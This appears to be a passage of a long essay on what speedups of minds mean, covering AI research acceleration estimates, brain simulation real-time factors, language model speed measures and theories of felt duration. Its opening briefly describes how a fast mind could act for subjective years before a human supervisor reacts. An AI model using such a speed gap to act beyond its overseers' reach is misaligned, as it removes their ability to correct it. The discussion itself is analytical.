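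Faster reactions can make a system easier to control. A helmsman with slow reactions tends to oversteer, so the boat swings from side to side, while quick corrections keep it straight. Sandberg calls this change a "cybernetic feedback shift". The danger is that the shift also works in reverse, so the steering fails if the boat speeds up and the helmsman's reactions don't.

An accelerated mind with a human supervisor is in that position. If the supervisor needs one minute to notice a problem and respond, a mind at k = 1,000,000 has 1.9 subjective years to act in the meantime. Sandberg adds that control can fail even when each part works properly, because the parts may interact in unexpected ways or fall out of sync.

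His main example is financial markets. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once prices were moving, a trader who acted only on the true news could lose money. Markets have automatic circuit breakers that halt trading, but these respond only to events their designers specified in advance.

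Greater speed also leaves less time to deliberate. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just enough time for a phone call, but it takes only five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between slow, medium and fast transitions to superintelligence. According to Sandberg, people in a medium transition may have time only for responses they prepared beforehand, and in a fast one human decisions come too late to matter. Sandberg doubts that anyone can slow technology in general but notes that governments can impose speed limits in particular areas, such as delays on stock exchanges.

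### Four meanings of "times faster"

Writers use "times faster" for at least four quantities. The first is serial speed, k, the rate at which one mind completes a chain of thoughts. The second is the number of copies working in parallel. The third is output per external year, which is how much finished work, such as code or papers, the minds produce. The fourth is progress per external year, which is how far that work advances their goal. A tenfold increase in one of these quantities can leave another nearly unchanged.

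In a 2024 survey, researchers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. This would multiply the available working time by 900. The employees estimated that overall AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of about five.

#### Research multipliers in *AI 2027*

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports this survey and uses it in a forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. The forecast begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI of which a company could run 30 copies for each of its researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. It specifies that this speedup refers to the time a task takes, and that the AI needn't think or write 30 times faster. The speedup therefore describes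 output per copy and doesn't determine k. An AI with a k of 10 could qualify if it avoided most of a human coder's false starts.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such an AI would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run on a limited supply of chips. They reached the second figure by estimating how much the faster coding would improve the experiments. It would let researchers give all the chips to the most urgent project for a while, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a result. The midpoints of these estimates multiply to 5.8, which they lowered to five. Amdahl's law also gives five if coding makes up 81 per cent of the work.

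Kokotajlo and Lifland also ask what would happen if every researcher worked 30 times faster, and estimate that progress would be seven times faster. Each researcher would have a thirtieth as much computing per subjective hour. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent, because research at the leading companies uses more computing, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. If each tenfold cut in computing reduces speed to 40 per cent, the figure for a thirtieth is 26 per cent, and progress is nearly eight times faster. With the poll's 60 per cent, progress is 14 times faster. The result therefore depends much more on the adjustment from 60 to 40 per cent than on the difference between 22 and 26 per cent.

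The full forecast has multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 for successively more capable AIs. These measure progress, so a multiplier of 25 means that one week of research with the AI improves the company's algorithms as much as 25 weeks without it, given the same hardware. The estimates are very uncertain. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the method behind the 5.8 estimate to the next AI, they got 417, rejected it as too high and used 25 instead. They acknowledge that this also counts against the multiplier of 5.

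*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups as large as 2,000-fold are possible only if nearly every part of AI research speeds up. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, from the same debate, gives an example with 200 research activities. If AI speeds up 190 of them enormously but not the other ten, which make up one per cent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

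A commenter on the first post replied that they would expect pure mathematics to progress more than a thousand times faster if somebody made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at a thousand times human speed. That is plausible, because mathematics needs few experiments and the extra copies could add to the gain from speed. The post's author then conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding, since Kokotajlo and Lifland define their AI researcher as matching the best humans at every part of the job. An activity the AI does badly can therefore delay the date when it meets the definition but can't limit the multiplier, though the AI would still have to wait for its experiments.

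#### Measured rates in 2026

By 2026 researchers could compare such forecasts with data from AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note for the research group METR, Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase in output implies researchers are at least twice as productive. The smaller number makes sense because when code becomes easier to produce, people also write code that wasn't worth the effort before.

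METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress itself, with a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

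Later in November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gave a larger figure, 7.1 times, after *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words that a prediction leaves open) rose from two per cent to 14 per cent.

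This is also progress per external year, but on a single measure, and it doesn't mean the models became capable seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) gives the example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

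| Claim | Factor | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's upload | 1,000,000 | Serial speed |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder, copies per researcher | 30 | Number of copies |
| The same coder, time per task | 30 | Output of each copy |
| Research with that coder | 5 | Progress in algorithms |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 | Output |
| METR on Anthropic's models | about 2 | Progress in capability |
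| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham on OpenAI's models | 7.1 | Progress in pretraining loss |

#### What caused the faster progress

Fast progress can have causes other than faster thinking. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a steep fall in loss, but only until OpenAI had caught up, so the next year or so of data should help test this explanation.

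The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so both companies may have had the same one-off gain at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models with the acceleration it found on three of four measures. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

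Anthropic's safety policy has separate tests for the rate of progress and its cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research could plausibly explain the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

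*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) argues that the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra research labour, though the shortage could still take effect later. Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion. If AI had sped up less than half of the work, progress couldn't have doubled, however fast that part became. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the increase, it multiplied the pace by about 1.8 and must have sped up at least 44 per cent of the work. Both figures are minimums, so the eventual limit could be three times the old pace or a thousand times.

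## How simulations and AI models are timed

Nobody has run an upload, so nobody has measured k for a human mind. Neuroscientists do measure a similar ratio when they simulate brain tissue, because they can compare the simulation's speed with that of the living tissue. A language model doesn't copy a particular brain, so measuring how fast it thinks requires choosing a human activity to compare it with.

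### The real-time factor

A brain simulation moves forward in small steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and ten thousand of those steps cover one second in the life of the tissue. That second is model time, the stretch of biological time that the simulation represents. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review a decade of such work and define the real-time factor as

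**real-time factor = wall-clock time / model time**

A factor of 10 means ten times slower than real time, and 0.1 means ten times faster. For a faithful emulation, k would be the reciprocal of this factor. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* uses the same definition and treats any factor below 1 as fast enough for real time.

Robotics often inverts this ratio. The robot simulator Gazebo divides simulated time by wall-clock time, so its real-time factor falls when the simulation slows down. *Closed Loop Interactions between Spiking Neural Network and Robotic Simulators* seems to use the same definition, since it describes the factor as breaking down when the network gets too big for the software. A factor of 0.5 therefore means half real-time speed under this definition and twice real-time speed under the inverse one.

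Inverting a real-time factor causes a larger error the further the factor is from 1. In 2018 a machine called SpiNNaker simulated a small circuit of cortex with a factor of 20, which means it ran 20 times slower than real time. A machine called neuroAIx simulated the same circuit in 2023 with a factor of 0.05, or 20 times faster than real time. Anyone who inverted these factors would think SpiNNaker was the faster machine and would misjudge the speed of each by a factor of 400.

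Descriptions of speed in words can also be misread. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) uses "sub-realtime" for runs that take less time than the biological activity they simulate, and so are faster than real time. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* reports a simulation of 20,098 fruit-fly neurons on a desktop PC at "1/35 of the real time". This is a speed, so one second of fly activity took 35 seconds to simulate. If the phrase were read as a duration, it would mean that the simulation ran 35 times faster than the fly.

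In parallel computing, as Senk and colleagues point out, "speedup" compares the wall-clock time a job takes in series with the wall-clock time it takes when many processors share it. If one second of model time takes 100 seconds on one processor and 10 seconds on 20, the speedup is 10, but the simulation still runs ten times slower than real time.

#### Keeping up on average

*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) separates true real time, in which the computer finishes every step on schedule, from mean real time, in which only the total running time matches. The difference matters when a simulated brain controls a robot, because the robot needs each signal on time. Neurons tend to fire in bursts, so some steps take far more computation than others. The 2018 SpiNNaker run was slow partly because its operators allowed two milliseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step,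 so that even the busiest steps would finish. A year later, with better software on the same kind of chip, SpiNNaker ran the circuit in true real time.

### What the measured simulations left out

In the best-known early result, from 2013, a team from the Japanese institute RIKEN and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. One second of model time took about 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, a real-time factor of 2,400. News reports described this as one per cent of a human brain, which is about right if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. The K computer didn't have enough memory for a whole-brain network, and on a machine a hundred times larger, each second of model time might still have taken about 40 minutes, rather than the 67 hours you get by multiplying by 100. The neurons were simple and randomly connected, so the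 run tested the software but showed little about how any real brain behaves.

Most later speed records were set with a much smaller network, a model published in 2014 of the circuitry beneath one square millimetre of cortex. It has about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, that is the smallest size at which a model can have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. Simulating one second of model time took several minutes at first. By 2018 a cluster of 12 ordinary computing nodes could do it in about 2.5 seconds, and in 2021 a single graphics card ran faster than real time, taking 0.7 seconds. The neuroAIx result of 0.05 seconds came from 35 FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular job.

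The neurons in this model are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Each adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The published times exclude the time spent building the network, and a steady or random input stands in for the rest of the brain. Teams check a run's accuracy by comparing its overall firing statistics with reference data. Senk and colleagues report that one standard test gives the same answer even if every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength, so some simulators can save memory by not storing individual strengths. This is fine for studying a typical circuit, but an upload would need the individual strengths, since the differences between them presumably store much of what a person has learned.

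The largest speedup comes from BrainScaleS, a machine whose neurons are physical circuits. An ordinary computer calculates a neuron's voltage step by step, but in BrainScaleS an actual voltage rises and falls about 10,000 times faster than in a living cell. This gives a real-time factor of 0.0001, so a day of model time takes under nine seconds. BrainScaleS matches the speed of Bostrom's book-reading upload, but so far only a scaled-down version of the cortical circuit fits on it.

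#### Flies and mice

Since 2024, researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated its 140,000 neurons on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which process spikes only when they occur. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) reports that a standard software simulation of the same brain takes 4.4 to 14 times as long as the biological activity it simulates, while the Loihi 2 simulation takes 0.054 to 5.8 times as long, depending on how active the network is.

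As with an upload that changes speed, the slow stretches affect the overall pace most. One second of model time at the quietest and one at the busiest would together take 5.9 seconds to simulate, which is about a third of real-time speed.

Ye then fitted a larger network, covering the male fly's brain and nerve cord, onto one FPGA. It has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. In 2,000 tests, the chip simulated each 100-millisecond stretch in 86.8 milliseconds on average and 93 at most, about 15 per cent faster than real time. The chip kept to real time on average but not at every step. In a detailed simulation of the chip, about eight per cent of steps overran, and an all-white image made the neurons so active that each stretch took 108 milliseconds.

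To fit the network on the chip, Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. A trained readout connected to the network classified images of handwritten digits, and the compression changed none of its 10,000 answers. The population's overall activity hardly changed either, but only 42 per cent of individual spikes still matched. Tiny disturbances probably alter the exact spikes in a living fly as well, so a mismatch doesn't show that the simulation has gone wrong. Both fly models leave out learning, because their connection strengths never change, and both give every connection the same delay of 1.8 milliseconds.

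The most detailed of the recent large simulations runs slower than real time. In November 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. The program models each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and calculates the ion flows and voltage in each compartment. Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, reports that each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute describes the cortex as resting, so the simulated mouse wasn't seeing or doing anything. The model also leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's neurons.

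| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Wall-clock time / model time | Speed relative to life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | K computer | 2,400 | 0.0004 |
| Cortical circuit, 2018 | about 80,000 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 0.05 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | about 80,000 | One graphics card | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | about 80,000 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 20 |
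| Cortical circuit, scaled down | fewer | BrainScaleS | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | almost 10 million | Fugaku | 32 | 0.03 |
| Fly brain, 2025 | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054 to 5.8 | 0.17 to 19 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | One FPGA | 0.87 | 1.15 |

Size alone doesn't explain the order. *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* cites a model of a cat's cerebellum with more than a billion neurons that ran in real time on 1,280 processors. The model has a hundred times as many neurons as the mouse cortex, but they are simple integrate-and-fire units. Most neurons in a cerebellum are also tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each, while a cortical neuron has thousands. A real-time factor therefore means little without the number of connections and the level of detail.

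### Why a fast circuit doesn't give a fast brain

The human cortex covers roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so a crude copy would need about 200,000 of these cortical circuits. Most of the difficulty lies in getting them to communicate. If they did not have to, each could run on its own set of 35 FPGAs, and seven million chips would run the whole cortex at 20 times biological speed.

A simulation running at 100 times real time has one microsecond of wall-clock time to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. An older version of InfiniBand, a common way of linking computers in a cluster, takes five microseconds to deliver a message, and a modern one takes half a microsecond. Even a single graphics card has delays. One popular simulator launches four small programs on the card at every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The launches therefore take at least ten microseconds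 per step, so the simulator can't run much faster than ten times real time, however fast the card calculates. In 2014, *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* had already identified communication between processes as a main limit.

Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive, and a simulator can use that time to deliver them, which makes its task a little easier. Wang and colleagues' software version of the fly brain calculated every 0.1 milliseconds but exchanged spikes only once per millisecond, because no spike was due until 1.8 milliseconds after it was sent. Neighbouring neurons in a mammal's cortex often respond sooner than that, so this method would help most with signals between distant regions.

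Memory is the other obstacle. At one byte each, the strengths of 10¹⁵ synapses would fill a petabyte, and Wang and colleagues expect that more realistic neurons or synapses would push a human-scale simulation beyond today's largest supercomputers. Learning adds more work because the computer must update the strengths as well as read them. Even a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's brain, built from adapted copies of the cortical circuit, is "far from real time" according to Senk and colleagues. They think 100 times biological speed is within reach for the single circuit, which covers one square millimetre of cortex and does not include learning.

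### How fast a language model is

A language model has no model time, so people usually compare its output with a person's instead. The result depends heavily on which output they choose.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service in 2025. English averages about three words for every four tokens, so that is 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, type at about 40 and read silently at about 240. At that rate, the model writes about 30 times as fast as people speak, 110 times as fast as they type and 19 times as fast as they read.

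A model also reads, so it is odd to compare its writing speed with a person's reading speed. It processes a prompt largely in parallel, which is much faster than writing one token at a time. A model that begins its answer two seconds after receiving a 7,500-word document has read it about 940 times faster than a person, who would need 31 minutes.

Measuring the time taken to finish a job usually gives a much smaller speedup. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts AI agents at "typically several times faster" than human experts on the software tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they vary with the company that runs the model and the tools around it. If "several" means four, an agent finishes a task that takes an expert two hours in half an hour.

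| Comparison | Person | Model | Apparent speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's writing, person's speech | 150 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 30 |
| Model's writing, person's typing | 40 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 110 |
| Model's writing, person's silent reading | 240 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 19 |
| Reading a 7,500-word document | 31 minutes | 2 seconds | 940 |
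| Completing a software task | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 4 |

All the rows describe the same model on the same hardware, yet the largest speedup is more than 200 times the smallest. None of these speedups is k. The first three rows treat a written word as equal to a word of human thought, which is doubtful because people think a good deal without words, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. If the model spends 2,800 tokens on reasoning and 200 on a 150-word answer, the answer takes 30 seconds. A person could say those 150 words in a minute, so the model is only twice as fast, compared with 30 times as fast without the reasoning tokens.

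Services also vary in whether they count tokens per user or across all users. A server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 1,000 users produces 50,000 tokens a second in total. The per-user rate measures serial speed, while the total mostly reflects how many conversations the server can handle at once.

Task time reflects skill as well as speed, although it seems the fairest measure because it includes hidden reasoning, waiting for programs to run and everything else the job requires. A person who already knows the answer, for example, will finish sooner without thinking any faster. Similarly, METR attributes much of the agents' advantage to taking fewer actions, since they often write working code in one go and have less to look up.

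METR's comparison also covers only tasks that the agents complete. Suppose each half-hour attempt has an even chance of success and the user can spot a failure at once. The average time to a correct result is then an hour, and the speedup falls from four to two. But actual success rates vary by task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again doesn't help with a task that the agent always fails, so it provides no speedup on those tasks.

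### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's best-known figures are also in hours, but they don't describe how long a model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

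**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. The formula does not include the model's own running time. Moving a model to chips ten times faster would therefore leave its horizon unchanged, unless the slower version had been running out of time. A model that took ten minutes on tasks that take humans two hours could have the same two-hour horizon as a model that took ten hours on them.

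In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate. That makes it a work-equivalent time. Because the labour must be serial, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour.

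Long horizons are especially easy to misread. METR extended its set of tasks in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is about 40 hours of the person's time, not the 168 hours in a calendar week. A model working at four times human speed would need ten hours, though the ratio for short tasks may not hold for long ones. At this doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, which could happen without the models writing any faster.

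The new results also depend on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A one-week horizon on software tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that a model can do a week of work like designing evaluations.

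Human completion time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

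The human times are uncertain as well, because experts differ in how fast they work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while hardly affecting the doubling time. Speedups based on task time also depend on human times, so an error of that size would change a fourfold speedup to as little as 1.7 or as much as 9.2.

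## Whether a faster mind feels more time pass

Clocks and benchmarks can measure how fast a simulation or an AI model runs, but not how long anything feels, so they can't establish that an external second would feel like 17 minutes to an upload at k = 1,000. Minsky made the same kind of claim about half a minute seeming as long as a year.

### From faster steps to longer feelings

Spelled out, the reasoning behind such claims has four premises:

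1. In one external hour, an upload at k = 1,000 completes steps that would take its original brain 1,000 hours.
2. The upload is conscious, and the same steps give it the same kinds of experience that they would give the brain.
3. How long an experience feels depends only on the steps behind it, not on how much external time they take.
4. Felt durations add up, so experiences that would fill 1,000 hours of a person's life amount to 1,000 hours of felt time.

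If all four are true, the upload feels 1,000 hours pass in one hour. The first follows from the definition of k. The second applies computational functionalism, the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. The third links computation to felt duration. Someone could accept the second and still think an experience lasting a thousandth of the time feels shorter.

The second premise is controversial even apart from the question of speed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to conscious computers, including the objection that conscious experience depends on physical time. Someone who holds this view could accept that thinking is a kind of computation but insist that it must run at a suitable pace. Integrated information theory, a rival to functionalism, explains experience by the physical causes and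 effects inside a system instead of the program it runs. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) uses the theory to trace the feeling of flowing time to units connected in a "directed grid". If that is right, a computer could run a brain's program at any speed without feeling time as the brain does, because its circuits might not be connected in that way.

Arguments for the third premise often rely on the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which specifies a sequence of states but not how long each one lasts. As Mogensen (2025) explains in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, this makes elapsed time look irrelevant to any mind that is essentially such a computation. He rejects the argument because a model that leaves out time may just be an incomplete model of something that happens in time.

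A commenter on a forum post also called *Welfare and Felt Duration* tried to save the argument without abstract models. The commenter imagined two identical brains going through the same physical events, one at twice the speed. Any timing mechanism in the faster brain would speed up along with everything else. This is more persuasive than the appeal to Turing machines, but it still assumes that only the relative timing of events matters.

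It also doesn't help much to say that the two minds couldn't tell the difference, because whether their experiences match depends on how we pair them. Mogensen imagines that someone records all the neural activity of a woman called Simone and reruns her life on a computer, once in less than an hour and once over decades. The two lives match if we pair each event in one with the same event in the other. They don't match if we pair events by clock time, since half an hour after the start one Simone is middle-aged and the other is a newborn. To choose between these pairings, we must already assume that either subjective time or external time is the right measure.

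If the second premise is true, the matching events support the more modest conclusion that whenever the original Simone thought something was taking ages, each copy has the same thought at the same point in its life. Whether the faster copy also feels more time per external hour depends on what felt duration is.

### Five accounts of felt duration

How long something feels isn't simply how long a person believes it lasted. Mogensen cites experiments in which people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long sounds lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute. Philosophers and psychologists have linked felt duration to at least five things:

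- How long a person judges the experience to have lasted. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that this impression, formed by looking back, is the closest thing a long experience has to a felt length.
- How many memories it leaves. An eventful week can seem longer afterwards than an empty one.
- How many conscious moments or mental events it contains.
- How finely the senses sample the world, as a high-speed camera takes more pictures per second.
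- How slowly outside events unfold compared with one's own thoughts. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, defends this account.

The next table applies each account to four cases: an upload watching an ordinary room at k = 1,000, a mind sped up a thousandfold together with its world, a mind whose computer pauses between steps, and a bored human at k = 1.

| Account | Upload watching a room | Mind and world sped up together | Mind paused between steps | Bored human |
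| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged duration | A second seems like 17 minutes | An hour in its world seems like an hour | The pause seems to last no time | Long at the time |
| Memories | Up to 1,000 times as many per external second | Usual number per subjective hour | The pause adds none | Short afterwards |
| Moments or mental events | 1,000 times as many per external second | Usual number per subjective hour | The pause adds none, unless a moment can last through it | Longer only if boredom adds some |
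| Perceptual sampling | Up to 1,000 times finer, if the camera allows | Unchanged relative to its world | No samples during the pause | Probably unchanged |
| Own mental pace | The room seems 1,000 times slower | Nothing seems slower | The pause adds no thoughts | The room seems slow |

The upload judges how long an event lasts using its sense of time, which is part of the simulated brain and speeds up with it. A clock in the room could correct that judgement. In memory, the event might seem stretched by much less than a thousandfold. A mug takes seven and a half subjective minutes to fall, but those minutes contain one nearly motionless scene and may leave little to remember. The upload will remember more if it spends them writing emails.

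Perceptual sampling has the odd result that felt time can depend on the camera. An ordinary camera that takes 60 pictures a second would send the upload a new one only every 17 subjective seconds. If felt time followed the rate of new pictures, a faster camera would make the upload's life feel longer without changing its thoughts. A defender could instead count the visual system's own processing rate, which is still a thousand times higher than a human's, but then the account is about internal events.

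Comparison with one's own thoughts is easier to apply. Conscious thinking runs at about four words a second if it keeps pace with speech. Phillips (2012), in *Attention to the Passage of Time*, uses this rate to show that thought could time even short events. A person can think roughly two words while the mug falls, and the upload can think 1,800.

#### The bored human

Boredom separates the accounts because an afternoon can drag while a person's k hardly changes. In a 1976 experiment that Phillips describes, people dealt cards for 42 seconds, knowing they would have to estimate the time. The average guess was 53 seconds for dealing into a single pile, 43 for sorting by colour and 31 for sorting by suit. The easiest task seemed 1.7 times as long as the hardest.

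Psychologists usually say a hard task draws attention away from time. Phillips thinks this means the task leaves less room for stray thoughts. Sorting cards by suit takes a lot of processing, most of it unconscious, so fewer conscious thoughts occur in the same 42 seconds.

The memory account fits time estimates that people didn't know they would have to make. In a 1980 study, people watched a beaker of liquid on an electric burner for 270 seconds, and for some of them it came to the boil during the last 30 seconds. Boiling shortened the estimates of people who knew in advance that they would have to judge the time, but lengthened the estimates of those who didn't. The second group had to rely on memory, and the boiling gave them one more thing to remember. A boring wait can therefore feel long while it lasts and seem short later, so no single account explains both.

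#### A mind sped up with its world

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a Speeded-Up Earth on which everything happens twice as fast. He used the example to argue that a man on Earth and his counterpart there would experience duration differently. Phillips argues that their experiences of duration would be identical, because each man compares the same events with the same thoughts. Chalmers has expressed sympathy with the view that Phillips defends.

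Hutter's uniform speedup uses the same idea, and *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* applies it to a mind and surroundings that are both simulated more slowly than real time.

The mental-pace account implies that nothing would feel slow to Fast Oscar, even though he has twice as many conscious moments per external hour. These claims are compatible because the first is about how events in his world seem to him, and the second compares his experience with a clock he can't see. Inferring felt time from k requires that kind of comparison, but most reports of time dragging or flying are about how events seem to the person.

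### Counting conscious moments

The most direct way to argue that a thousandfold speedup produces a thousand times as much felt time seems to be counting experiences. Mogensen discusses such a theory by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, who holds that consciousness comes in separate frames and that each frame feels like one unit of time.

Some experiments suggest that human vision works in frames. Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways offsets in opposite directions. Two offsets cancelled each other if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, even though the second and third were much closer together. This suggests that the brain processes a block of about 450 milliseconds and then starts another. Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a brain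 wave with 8 to 12 cycles a second. One team reported that people judged durations as longer when a weak alternating current sped up this rhythm and shorter when the current slowed it down.

A person would have about two frames a second by the first estimate and about ten by the second. An upload at k = 1,000 would have a thousand times as many either way, so the disagreement doesn't affect the ratio. A bigger problem is that, as Mogensen points out, a mind could in principle have a continuous stream of experience, which would contain no definite number of frames.

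*Entropic Time, Psychophysics, and Deformed Neural Dynamics* (2026) reaches the thousandfold conclusion more quickly. It calls the link between a higher rate of internal events and a longer subjective duration "an unavoidable consequence" of three principles. But one of these principles, that the number of distinguishable internal events determines subjective duration, already assumes most of what the paper is meant to show.

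Lee objects to the idea that felt duration consists of the number of events, because a flow of events can't by itself produce a feeling of duration. Closing your eyes removes a huge amount of information from consciousness but doesn't make time seem to speed up. We can distinguish much briefer intervals by hearing than by sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly for sounds. In his view, the rate of events affects felt time only if some mechanism in the brain uses it as a clock. An upload would have a copy of any such mechanism, so it could still judge that a second had lasted 17 minutes.

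#### Whether felt time adds up

Lee also rejects the fourth premise. He considers the idea that stretches of experience have an intrinsic felt length, which we could add up like metres, and tests it on two people called Quickly and Slowly. One second feels as long to Slowly as two seconds feel to Quickly. The names describe how fast time seems to pass for them, so Slowly has the faster brain and resembles an upload at k = 2.

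Suppose both have a steady ache for five minutes. They feel the same thing at every instant, so we can match their experiences moment by moment, and nothing remains that could make Slowly's ache feel longer. Slowly may have more thoughts during the ache, and it may seem longer in retrospect, but Lee treats these as facts about other mental states. By the same reasoning, five minutes and fifteen minutes of an unchanging ache do not feel intrinsically different to a single person. Lee admits this sounds paradoxical.

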